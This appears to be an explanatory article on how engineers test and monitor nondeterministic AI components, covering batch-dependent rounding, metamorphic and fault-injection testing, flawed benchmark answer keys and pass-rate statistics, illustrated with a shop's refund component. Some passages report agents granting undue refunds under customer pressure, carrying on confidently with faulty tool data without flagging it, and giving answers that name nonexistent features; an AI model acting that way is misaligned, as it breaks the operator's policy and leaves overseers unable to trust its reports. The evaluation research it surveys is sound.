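# Trusting the outputs of adaptive AI systems: how engineers test, monitor and rely on AI components

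## What is being trusted, and why do its answers vary?

An AI component is a part of a software system that uses a trained model to produce its output. The model is often a large language model, which generates text. The surrounding software sends it a request and acts on the reply. Companies use such components to sort mail, read invoices, write code and answer customers. They differ from conventional software in two ways that matter to anyone vouching for them. First, no programmer wrote the rule that leads from an input to an answer, so nobody can check the rule by reading it. Second, the same input can give different outputs on different runs, which engineers call nondeterminism.

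Many AI components are also adaptive systems, whose behaviour changes after release. The supplier may replace the model with a new version, the operator may retrain it, the component may store memories of earlier cases, or the data it reads may change. A customer who gets different answers on Monday and Tuesday cannot tell whether nondeterminism or adaptation caused the difference. The distinction matters because engineers can measure nondeterminism with tests at release, but adaptation can make those tests out of date.

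Engineers gather evidence about a component mainly by verifying it, which means checking its outputs against stated requirements, and by monitoring it in operation for errors and for changes in its inputs or behaviour. Neither is much use until someone has defined failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs that definition, a description of the conditions in which the system will work, and evidence that fits both. They also insist on testing the whole system, not just the model. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing even though no single part has obviously broken.

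Trustworthiness here means how dependably a system does its job under the stated conditions. Trust is people's attitude towards the system, and they may trust a poor system or ignore a good one. Reliance means acting on an output, which is what ultimately costs or saves money. Reliance is calibrated when people act on correct outputs and not on incorrect ones.

### The refund component

Suppose an online shop uses an AI component to handle refund requests. The component reads the customer's message and the order record, then returns a decision and an amount. It handles 10,000 requests a day and gets 4% of them wrong, meaning the decision or the amount departs from the shop's refund policy. A wrong refund costs the shop $50 on average, and having a person check a decision costs $1.50.

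So the component makes 400 mistakes a day, which cost $20,000, or $2 per request. Checking every request by hand would cost $15,000 a day. Because the two sums are close, the value of checking depends heavily on how many mistakes the checkers catch. A clerk who approves everything unread is not calibrating their reliance on the system, because they approve the 400 wrong outputs as readily as the 9,600 right ones. The clerk may well feel that the system has earned this treatment, since the approvals are right 96% of the time.

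Pan and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as a real example of this kind of failure. The airline's chatbot had given a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. To choose the next token, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate routine, the decoder, then picks a token. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation.

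*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a small example in which a customer-support system has just read "refund order please". The vocabulary has four entries, each standing for a next step, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Softmax raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, giving 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, then divides each result by their total, 19.13. The most likely step therefore has a probability of 12.18 / 19.13, or 63.7%.

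A setting called temperature changes how strongly the probabilities favour the highest-scoring option. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature widens the gaps between scores and a high one narrows them.

| Next step | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
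| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Most decoders sample by dividing the range from 0 to 1 among the options in proportion to their probabilities, then choosing the option whose section contains a randomly drawn number. At temperature 1, a draw below 0.637 means looking up the order, and a draw just above it means escalating the case. If 10,000 customers sent this same message, about 6,370 would have their order looked up and about 190 would get an immediate denial, only because of the draw.

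Engineers use sampling because it gives more varied text, and they can control it fairly easily. The "random" numbers come from a deterministic algorithm, which produces the same draws if it starts from the same value, called a seed. Engineers can also set the temperature to zero. Because the software can't divide by zero, it treats this setting as an instruction to take the most likely token every time, without a random draw. Identical requests should then get identical answers, and many test suites assume that they do.

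Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to two small models. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text. At temperature zero, the outputs varied much less, but the number of distinct texts was still 24% of the number of runs for one model and 9% for the other.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

The remaining variation starts with how computers store numbers. A floating-point number, the usual format for non-integers, has a limited number of significant digits and an exponent that sets its scale. When a computer adds a very large number to a very small one, digits of the small one can be lost. The sum of several numbers can therefore depend on the order in which they are added, unlike in ordinary arithmetic.

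Grouping the same numbers differently can change a computer's answer, because the computer rounds intermediate results. For example, the exact value of 0.1 + 1e20, where 1e20 is a one followed by twenty zeros, needs 22 digits. The double-precision format keeps about 16, so the sum is rounded to 1e20 and the 0.1 is lost. Computing (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 therefore gives 0, whereas 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1 because the two large numbers cancel first.

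That example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that traces how such rounding affects the answers users see. A language model computes each score through very long sums, and a graphics processor splits each sum among many computing cores. Thinking Machines Lab ran one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, and the results were identical to the last bit. The variation in answers therefore could not come from adding numbers in whatever order the cores happened to finish, as many people had assumed.

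The answers vary because the server's traffic varies. A server saves money by processing several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. To run fast, the low-level routines add the same numbers in a different order for small and large batches. This slightly changes the last digits of the scores, which can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied for first place. The server would produce the same answers if it received the same requests in the same batches, but customers can't see or control what others are sending, so the answers look random to them. The server lacks batch invariance, the property that a request gets the same result whatever else is in its batch.

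Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero, asking for 1,000 tokens each time. The model returned 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the engineers replaced the model's numerical routines with versions that always add numbers in the same order, the model returned the same text all 1,000 times.

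Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true, incidentally. The texts differed, and at that first fork at least the facts did not.

Like batching, prefix caching can let a server's other requests affect an answer. Many servers keep the intermediate results for the opening of a request and reuse them when another request starts the same way. This would suit the refund component, since every request would open with the same instructions and policy. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) separated the effect of caching from that of batching by sending requests one at a time at temperature zero. Repeated runs matched in all 277,280 tokens with caching off, but answers began to differ from the uncached ones when caching was on, because reuse also changes how the sums are grouped. A team that tests one request at a time may therefore still see answers vary.

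### How large the differences are

Most of the variation in a model's output probabilities is negligible. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times, alongside different prompts each time, and recorded the ten highest probabilities at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points across the runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 points. Results were similar across four models and four kinds of processor.

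Nearly all the sizeable movement was in tokens whose probability was neither near zero nor near one, because of how softmax turns scores into probabilities. With two candidates, a small change *d* in the gap between their scores changes the leader's probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)*d*, which is a quarter of *d* when *p* is 50% and about a hundredth of *d* when *p* is 99%. The rounding error in the scores is similar in both cases, but it only has a noticeable effect when neither candidate is strongly favoured. For the shop, this suggests that clear-cut refunds should mostly come out the same each time and that most of the variation will be in borderline ones, where mistakes are also easiest to make and hardest to spot.

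Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared the tokens a small model chose when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 choices, 62 (0.19%) changed. In every case, the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other. No choices changed when the model processed the texts alone a second time.

Even a rate of 0.19% can affect many answers, because an answer has many tokens and one flip is enough to make it diverge. In a separate test, with a coarser number format and a model they had trained further on maths problems, the same researchers counted 197 flips in about 30,000 choices, or 0.65%. The answers averaged 119 tokens. If flips are independent, an answer of that length has a 54% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9935^119). The researchers found that 53.8% of the answers diverged.

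In their study, the disturbance also depended on text length. At 512 tokens, one model showed no disturbance at any batch size they tried. At 384 tokens, more than half of its choices showed some disturbance in batches of 8 or 16. A team that tested only 512-token messages would wrongly conclude that its system was perfectly repeatable.

Server-side variation changes the wording of answers much more often than it changes the results. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and found that the answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports a 500-problem test, with the model's weights compressed to four bits, in which caching altered the text of 45.4% of the solutions. Only 12 of the 500 changed between right and wrong; nine became right and three became wrong, a difference that chance could easily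 explain. In general, server-side variation probably changes which cases go wrong without making the component noticeably better or worse on average.

That doesn't help a customer whose refund decision changed. If refund decisions were as sensitive to server load as the answers to those maths problems, which nobody has shown, the outcomes of about 250 of the shop's 10,000 daily requests would depend on the load on a server the shop doesn't run.

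### Why agents amplify small differences

The refund component makes one decision and stops. Many newer systems are agents, in which a model works in a loop, choosing and using software tools until it judges the task done. Hydari and Iqbal point out that such a system contains two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, each token influences the tokens after it. In the outer loop, the finished text becomes an action, the action produces a result, and the model reads that result before its next step. If one token differs between two runs, so that one run looks up the order and the other escalates the case, the model has different information to work from in each. The two runs are then addressing different problems, and there is no reason to expect them to converge.

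*Same Request, Different Answer* reports that caching changed 3.5% of an uncompressed 16-bit model's single answers to maths problems. When the same model worked through longer tasks with tools, making about ten requests per task, caching changed the course of 37.4% of the tasks. Ten independent 3.5% chances of a change would give a 30% chance of at least one, so much of the increase could be due to the larger number of requests, although the two kinds of task are too different for an exact comparison. Compressing the model's weights to four bits, as people often do to run models on cheaper hardware, raised the share of longer tasks affected to 82.5%.

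In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then led to different solutions. Setting the temperature to zero did not prevent this. An agent can also encounter changes unrelated to arithmetic, such as a database row that someone has updated since the last run or a web service that fails to respond in time.

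Even here, much of the visible variation is only wording. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that fewer than 5% of agents' closing messages matched exactly, even when the agents had made the same tool calls in the same order. The shop should mind if two customers are given different amounts, but not if their apologies are phrased differently.

### What repeatability costs

Since the cause is known, engineers can remove it, but the software then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab measured the slowdown by asking a smaller model for 1,000 short texts. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55, and a version with one improved routine took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* described a repeatable mode for SGLang, a widely used open-source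 program for serving models. The mode was 34% slower on average. It accepts a seed for each request, so even answers sampled at higher temperatures repeat exactly. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

Making outputs repeatable now slows models down much less than it did, at least in the laboratory. The repeatable modes built into SGLang and its main rival, vLLM, stay stable by allowing only one conservative routine for each operation. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues measured these modes on two larger models, and each token took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long as normal. Their own system, Detent, keeps the fast routines and fixes only the few settings that would otherwise change with the batch, and it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal. A cruder method is to compute with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw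 no flips with this method, which required roughly double the memory and computation.

Engineers have all of these options only if they run the model themselves. A team that uses a model through an outside company's interface can set the temperature and perhaps a seed, but it usually can't control batches, caches or number formats, so it has to accept some variation.

The shop still has to decide whether repeatability is worth the trade-off. Repeatability lets an engineer replay the exact case when something has gone wrong, and it helps the team tell whether its latest edit changed a test result, but it does not make the answers correct.

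### Repeatable and wrong

Suppose the shop's policy allows returns within 30 days of delivery, but the component counts from the date of the order. A customer whose parcel took two weeks to arrive asks for a refund 35 days after ordering, and the component wrongly refuses. If the same request is run 1,000 times on a perfectly repeatable server, the component will make the same mistake every time.

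Errors of this kind are common wherever researchers have looked for them. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) gave models altered versions of questions, such as paraphrases or reordered options. Of 23,170 observations, 5.24% were highly consistent and incorrect, and in 77.7% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to all three variants. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), an agent attempted each question ten times. It was right every time on 64 questions and wrong every time on 23. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found the same pattern in coding agents. It tested four models on 50 programming tasks each, and one of them, Llama 4, consistently settled on a wrong fix in 33.

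Consistency is still some evidence that an AI agent is right, but it is a poor guide on hard questions, where it is needed most. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* compared test conditions by how similarly agents used their tools from run to run. Agents got 90.2% of tasks right in the more consistent half of the conditions and 61.2% in the other half. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard question, and 52 of them were scored as wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers in an unexpected form, which leaves about 36 of the 61 consistent but wrong.

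The refund component's 4% could therefore mean two different things. Perhaps every request has a 4% chance of going wrong on each run. Then running each request twice would give one right and one wrong answer in 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 of cases, or about 770 a day, and each disagreement would flag a request worth checking. Or perhaps the same 400 requests go wrong on every run. The error rate and the $20,000 are the same, but the two runs always agree, so rerunning cannot reveal the mistakes. A real component will have some errors of each kind. To find the repeatable ones, the shop has to compare the output with something other than the model's own answers, such as the written policy, the delivery date in the order record or the judgement of someone who knows both.

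## How do you test a component that has many acceptable answers?

Every software test needs a way to decide whether an output is correct, which testers call the test oracle. In ordinary software, the oracle is often a stored answer. For example, a programmer records that three $20 shirts cost $60, and the test fails if the program returns any other total. Stored answers work badly for text. Suppose the refund component also writes the message telling the customer the outcome. "We've refunded your $50" and "Your $50 refund is on its way" are both fine, and the component may produce either on any given run, but a test that stores one will reject the other. If tests keep failing on good answers, the team soon stops reading the results.

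Computer scientists call the difficulty of deciding what counts as correct the oracle problem. It is older than language models, but they make it worse. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that the right answer can depend on who is asking, since a product manager and a technical lead may need different replies to the same question. Storing more answers doesn't help much either. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) argues that models are so sensitive to phrasing, and their failures so sparse, that it can take millions of test inputs to be confident in a model, far more than anyone will pay people to label.

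Most practical methods therefore check something narrower than the whole text. They vary a great deal in cost, and each lets through some errors.

### Tests without an answer key

The cheapest tests leave out the model. A unit test checks one small piece of code in isolation and works only if that code behaves the same way every time. The AI Alliance's *Testing Problems Caused by Generative AI Nondeterminism*, an industry group's guide for developers, describes the usual solution, which is to replace the unpredictable part with a test double, a stand-in that always returns the same thing. The shop's engineers could write a fake model that always replies "approve, $50", then check that the surrounding code sends $50 to the right card. Another fake could return an empty reply. These tests run in milliseconds and incur no model fees, but they can't show whether the real model would have been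 right to approve.

For a little more money, engineers can run the real model and check the form of its output. The decision must be "approve", "refuse" or "escalate", the amount must be a number, and a refusal must come with a reason. This check passes any answer in the right format, even a wrong one. Some teams also accept any text that is close enough to a known good answer, which is risky for refunds because "You will receive $50" and "You will receive $500" differ by one character.

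A property test goes further by stating a rule that every output must obey, then running the component on many inputs, often generated by a program, to find one that breaks the rule. For example, a refund must never exceed the order total, and a refused request must have an amount of zero. Checking these rules requires the order record but no answer key, so the shop can test 10,000 invented orders as easily as ten. The rules don't catch a refund that is within limits but undeserved, such as $80 back on an $80 coat that the customer has worn for a year.

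Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes an example refund test with a $100 limit. A component that paid $95 on a $40 claim would be within that limit.

Engineers can catch more errors by putting more of the policy into the rules. The rule "Never refuse for lateness within 30 days of delivery" would expose a component that wrongly counts from the order date. But a team that keeps adding rules will end up writing a second refund program, and if rules could settle every request, the shop would not need a model. The shop needs the model for judgments that are hard to write as rules, such as whether "the zip went funny" describes a defect.

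### Comparing two answers with each other

Metamorphic testing, proposed by Chen, Cheung and Yiu in 1998, lets a tester check a program without knowing the correct output. The tester changes an input in a known way, runs the program on both versions and checks that the two outputs are related as they should be. In Terragni's example, a number and its negative must have the same square, so the tester can compare the two results without knowing what the square is. The shop can apply the same idea to customers' messages. "My jacket arrived torn" and "The jacket was ripped when I opened the parcel" should lead to the same decision, whatever that decision is. The shop can use one such rule, called a metamorphic relation, to make a test from each message it has.

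The relation has to suit the output. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not change the label. If the program awarded stars out of five, the same change would be a bad test, because an extra star would be reasonable.

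Terragni's group collected 191 relations from 1,024 papers on language processing, automated 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three models. On average, 18% of the tests failed. The group checked 937 of the failures by hand and judged about 62% to be real faults. At those rates, 1,000 reworded messages would raise 180 alarms, nearly 70 of them false. The models (GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2) are old, and a current one may well fail less often, but better models won't remove false alarms caused by the tests.

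Most of them do come from there. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) found in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* that the most common cause was a faulty change to the input, such as a paraphrase that altered the meaning. Another was that it is hard to decide whether two free-text answers mean the same thing. The shop would largely avoid this second problem by comparing only decisions and amounts. It would still need to check its paraphrases and run the unchanged message twice, since some decisions will differ between runs without any rewording.

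Rewording tests, like repeated runs, miss consistent mistakes. The component that counts from the order date will refuse the customer with the slow parcel however the customer phrases the request. But a relation can also require the output to change. That customer's request came 21 days after delivery, which is in time. If a tester changes the record so that the parcel arrived after two days instead of 14, the request comes 33 days after delivery, which is too late, and the decision should switch from approval to refusal. The faulty component refuses both times, so it fails the test, and nobody had to label either case.

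### Cases with known answers

When rules and comparisons can't determine the right answer, someone has to decide what it is. The shop could take 50 past requests, ask two experienced clerks to decide each one separately, and keep those on which they agree. Anthropic similarly recommends using 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, each clear enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. It also advises writing a reference solution for each task, a known good output that passes every check, to prove that the task can be passed.

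This is affordable on a small scale. At the shop's $1.50 per check, two clerks can label 50 cases for $150, although disputed cases will take longer than routine ones. Labelling a million cases would cost $1.5 million, even with only one clerk checking each. But a small set won't reveal errors on the kinds of cases it leaves out. It also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate, since a component with a 4% error rate would get only about two of the 50 wrong.

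The choice of cases matters as much as their number. In *From weeks to a day*, Saberidokht describes how Airbnb evaluates its language-model systems by sampling inputs in proportion to real traffic, then deliberately adding rare languages, unusual kinds of input and cases from past incidents. Adding these cases is a sensible way to find faults, but the overall pass rate then no longer estimates the error rate customers experience. A team can still estimate that rate by scoring its sample of ordinary traffic separately.

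Airbnb runs these cases through the entire production system because parts that its engineers had checked individually could still behave unexpectedly when combined. In one such bug, a preparatory step cut off a field the model relied on. If the shop's software dropped the delivery date in this way, the unit tests on either side of the fault might all pass, and the model would make a reasonable decision from an incomplete record.

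### Final states and broken tools

When a system takes actions as well as giving answers, a tester can check what it did and ignore how it worded its replies. *τ-bench* (2024) made this approach popular with simulated customer-service tasks in retail and airline settings. A language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, *τ-bench* compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced, and checks that the customer received any information they should have. The shop could do the same by sending the system a request, using a copy of its database, and then checking that exactly one refund exists, for the right amount and against the right order.

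The conversation alone can be misleading. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a *τ-bench* task in which a customer with a damaged office chair chose a replacement and explicitly confirmed the exchange. The agent then submitted an exchange that listed the original chair as its own replacement, although the customer's side of the conversation suggested the matter was settled.

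State checks often can't distinguish a correct refusal from doing nothing, because both can leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returned immediately without doing anything passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. To distinguish the two, the shop would need to check that the component had recorded a refusal and told the customer.

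Advice differs on whether to check an agent's intermediate steps too. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers hadn't thought of. Huo and colleagues argue that many failures are visible only in the record of steps. Both can be right. The shop doesn't need to check whether an agent reads the policy before or after the order, but it should fail any run that pays out without verifying the customer's identity, even if the refund turns out to be correct. Anthropic's own refund example requires an identity check.

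The most expensive tests break things on purpose, which requires a realistic copy of the system and a way to damage it in a controlled manner. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies to agents the practice of chaos engineering, which began at Netflix, where engineers deliberately caused failures in live systems to see whether the service survived. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects seven kinds of detectable fault:

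- a tool that times out
- a tool that is unavailable
- malformed output
- a changed data format
- a partial response
- stale information
- contradictory evidence

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) separately tests outputs that are plausible but wrong, which don't trigger an ordinary error message. It keeps these faults realistic by modeling them on incidents from 1,774 code repositories that use MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

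Agents do not handle bad data reliably. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) ran five agents through 120 scenarios with faulty tools. The best passed 105 and the weakest 77. When an agent failed, it usually used the incorrect data confidently and carried on without signalling a problem. In the shop, an agent could refuse a refund because last week's copy of the order record still lists the returned coat as missing. *AgentCheck* records the tools' real responses and replays them with one altered, so a developer can test a fix against the same fault.

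Fault tests can also reveal a double refund. Suppose the payment service pays the customer but its confirmation gets lost. If the software tries again, the customer may receive another $50. If it instead assumes success whenever a confirmation is missing, a customer whose payment failed will receive nothing. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, staged 200 crashes and repeated requests in a test system. Simpler versions of the software repeated the action in 117 of them, and a version with a full set of safeguards never did. Xu also tested a version that prevented duplicates but didn't check with the receiving system after a crash. It repeated nothing, so it would have passed a test that only counts payments, but in all 100 cases where the crash came after the action, it could not determine whether the action had happened.

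Fault injection covers only the faults that someone thought to inject, and many teams inject none. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests concerned security, performance, resilience or similar qualities, and most of those were about security. There is also no agreed way to tell when a team has tested enough. Engineers can at least measure what share of a conventional program's statements the tests have executed, but there is no accepted equivalent for the paths an agent might take.

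### How test sets go wrong

Answer keys are wrong surprisingly often. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* and found errors in 25. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had database or grading errors. When the researchers removed the flawed tasks, the share of tasks that a model passed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 models.

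Their search began with tasks that almost every agent failed, so it was better suited to finding keys that reject good answers than keys that accept bad ones. The agent that did nothing and passed shows that keys can also accept bad answers. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that a corrected edition, *τ-bench Verified*, has since repaired dozens of invalid tasks.

Tests outside customer service also contain errors. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) traced 218 of 660 failures (33%) on a test of data-processing agents to the test itself. It also dropped 30 columns of expected results because engineers could not agree on the correct values. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research. The grader had been rejecting "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed this and other bugs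 and gave the model a less restrictive setup.

The shop's own answer key would have similar faults. If a clerk approved a late return as a favour and the engineers stored that approval as the correct answer, they would be testing the component against a policy that doesn't exist. Anthropic suggests that a task is probably broken if a capable model fails it on every one of many attempts, but the only real remedy is for someone to read the failures.

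A test set with a perfect answer key can still be unlike real traffic. If 90% of the shop's test cases deserve a refund, a component that approves everything will score 90%. Near-duplicates cause a less obvious version of this problem, because 50 cases about late parcels mostly test one thing 50 times. Real customers also argue. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 *τ-bench* tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break policy, and counted how often the agent granted an undue credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to do so as Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though their overall scores were roughly equal, so a shop that compared only those scores could have made an expensive mistake.

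The remaining danger comes from using the test set as intended, to find failures and fix them. Suppose the component refunds a wedding dress that the customer has obviously worn. An engineer adds a sentence about wedding dresses to its instructions, and the case now passes, but the component still refunds a suit worn to a funeral. After a few months of such repairs, the component may do very well on the 50 test cases and no better on the 10,000 that arrive each day. This is called overfitting. Engineers usually guard against it by keeping some cases out of sight while editing and running them only before a release. Once someone has used a hidden case to guide an edit, it can no longer serve this purpose, so engineers need to keep adding new ones.

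### What teams do in practice

For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people at Microsoft who were building products on language models. They also surveyed a larger group and received 332 responses, 182 of them about language-model features. Fewer than 3% of those invited replied, so the percentages are rough. Of the respondents, 76.6% reported manual effort in testing, 43.3% had tried checks that accept a range of answers, and 29.6% had tried automatic evaluations on a schedule. One interviewee said the hardest part was deciding what a bug was. Another complained that engineers treated evaluations like unit tests and expected a 100% pass rate, when 63 failures might simply show the model's limits.

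Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners for *Results-Actionability Gap* between February and May 2025, at organisations from tiny start-ups to very large companies. Twelve began with "vibe checks", informal trials to see whether the answers felt right, and nearly all collected feedback from users. But 17 of the 19 had trouble turning their results into improvements. One team measured groundedness, meaning how well the retrieved documents support an answer, and had no plan for acting on the score. A member asked, "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?"

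A poor score could come from the instructions, the model, the document search or some combination of them. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend deciding early how the team will detect each likely failure and what it will then adjust, logging the effect of each change, and changing one thing at a time. They also defend vibe checks, which earlier researchers had treated as a stopgap, as a necessary response to systems whose quality is hard to measure. Their defense is persuasive for tone, but much less so for refund amounts. The interviews are self-reports from people recruited largely through professional networks, but the complaint that poor scores are hard to trace seems right. It is a good argument for narrow tests, because "the refund exceeded the order total" gives an engineer somewhere to start and a quality score of 4.6 out of 10 doesn't.

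Airbnb had trouble telling whether anything had improved. It uses language models to write some of its reference answers, and Saberidokht reports that about three-quarters of these changed when the engineers regenerated them from identical inputs. The grading model's scores also varied by about 1% between runs, while the team was looking for improvements of only 1–3%. The engineers therefore stored every reference answer and score, and reused them until something relevant changed. This also saved a lot of work, because more than half the outputs from competing versions were identical. Reusing stored answers and scores makes comparisons repeatable, but it also repeats any errors in the reference answers.

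Some teams use a release gate, a rule that blocks a new version unless its test results meet set thresholds. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) followed one such gate for four weeks on a marketing assistant that was not yet public. The gate measured task success, memory of earlier conversation, speed, safety and whether answers cited evidence, then promoted the version, held it for review or rejected it. Over 38 runs, it promoted 36 versions and rejected two. Both rejections came in the first two runs, when only 50% of the answers that needed evidence cited any, below the 80% threshold.

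That is weak evidence that the gate works. It caught one obvious problem at the start that ordinary software tests would have missed. After that it never held or rejected anything, which could mean that the assistant was sound or that the gate was insensitive. Two people who judged 60 of the answers without seeing the gate's verdicts agreed with it 67% and 63% of the time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.17 and 0.00. Some of the disagreement doesn't count against the gate, because it had rejected 16 of the answers for slowness, which a reader of the text couldn't see. But it had also accepted answers that named nonexistent product features.

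Maiorano's test set grew from 59 to 133 cases during the study, and the success rate gradually fell from about 100% to the mid-to-high 90s. Maiorano takes this as evidence against overfitting, but it is weak evidence because adding harder cases would lower the score whether or not the team had overfitted to the old ones. A better check would compare the score on new cases, before anyone has tuned for them, with the score on old cases of similar difficulty.

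The thresholds also need to fit the job. Maiorano's gate required 80% task success, which may be reasonable for an internal marketing assistant. At the shop, a component that barely met that standard would make 2,000 mistakes a day and cost $100,000, five times as much as the present one.

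## How many runs show that it is reliable?

Suppose the shop's test set has grown to 200 past requests, picked at random from ordinary traffic, and the refund component gets 192 of them right, a pass rate of 96%. A different 200 requests would probably have given a slightly different figure, and so might the same 200 on another day. The 96% is therefore only an estimate of the share of all the shop's requests that the component handles correctly.

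### The margin of error

Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that contains the true value in a stated share of samples, usually 95%. The Wilson interval is a good choice for pass rates. It contains every true rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error for *n* cases is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 192 passes in 200, the interval runs from about 92.3% to 98.0%.

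The more familiar Wald interval calculates the standard error from the observed rate and extends the same distance on either side of that rate. It works badly near 100%. If all 200 cases passed, the Wald interval would run from 100% to 100%, as though mistakes were impossible, while the Wilson interval would start at 98.1%. For this reason, *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), a proposed standard for evaluating language-model tools in software engineering, recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results.

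For the shop, the interval means between 200 and 770 mistakes a day, costing roughly $10,000 to $38,000. Checking every request costs $15,000, so 200 cases are too few to show whether the mistakes cost more than the checking. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. At this pass rate, a margin of one percentage point either way takes about 1,500 cases, and half a point takes about 5,900.

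### When nothing fails

By the rule of three, a team that sees no failures in *n* independent runs can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For example, 300 clean runs put the rate below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of all 300 runs passing would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%, and a higher rate would make that chance smaller. The limit 3/*n* is the approximate solution of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, where *p* is now the failure rate.

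A failure rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 100 wrong refunds a day. The shop would need 30,000 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

A single failure among the 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the engineers then fix the fault, they need 300 new runs, preferably on fresh cases, because the 299 passes came from the old version. The rule also assumes that the test catches failures, but a format check often misses them.

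### Why five runs of one case are not five cases

Labelling cases costs more than running them, so the shop might run each of its 200 cases five times. Treating the 1,000 answers as separate cases would give a margin of 1.2 points either way, which is correct if every request has the same 4% chance of going wrong on each run. But if the same eight cases fail every time, the 800 repeat answers add no information, and the margin is still 2.7 points.

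*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that covers both situations and everything in between. The variance of the pass rate estimated from *n* cases, which is its standard error squared, is (*V* + *R*/*K*)/*n*. *V* measures how much the chance of success differs between cases, *R* is the average variance between runs of the same case, and *K* is the number of runs per case. Extra runs shrink only the *R* term. In Miller's worked example, the cases' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Running each case twice cuts the variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

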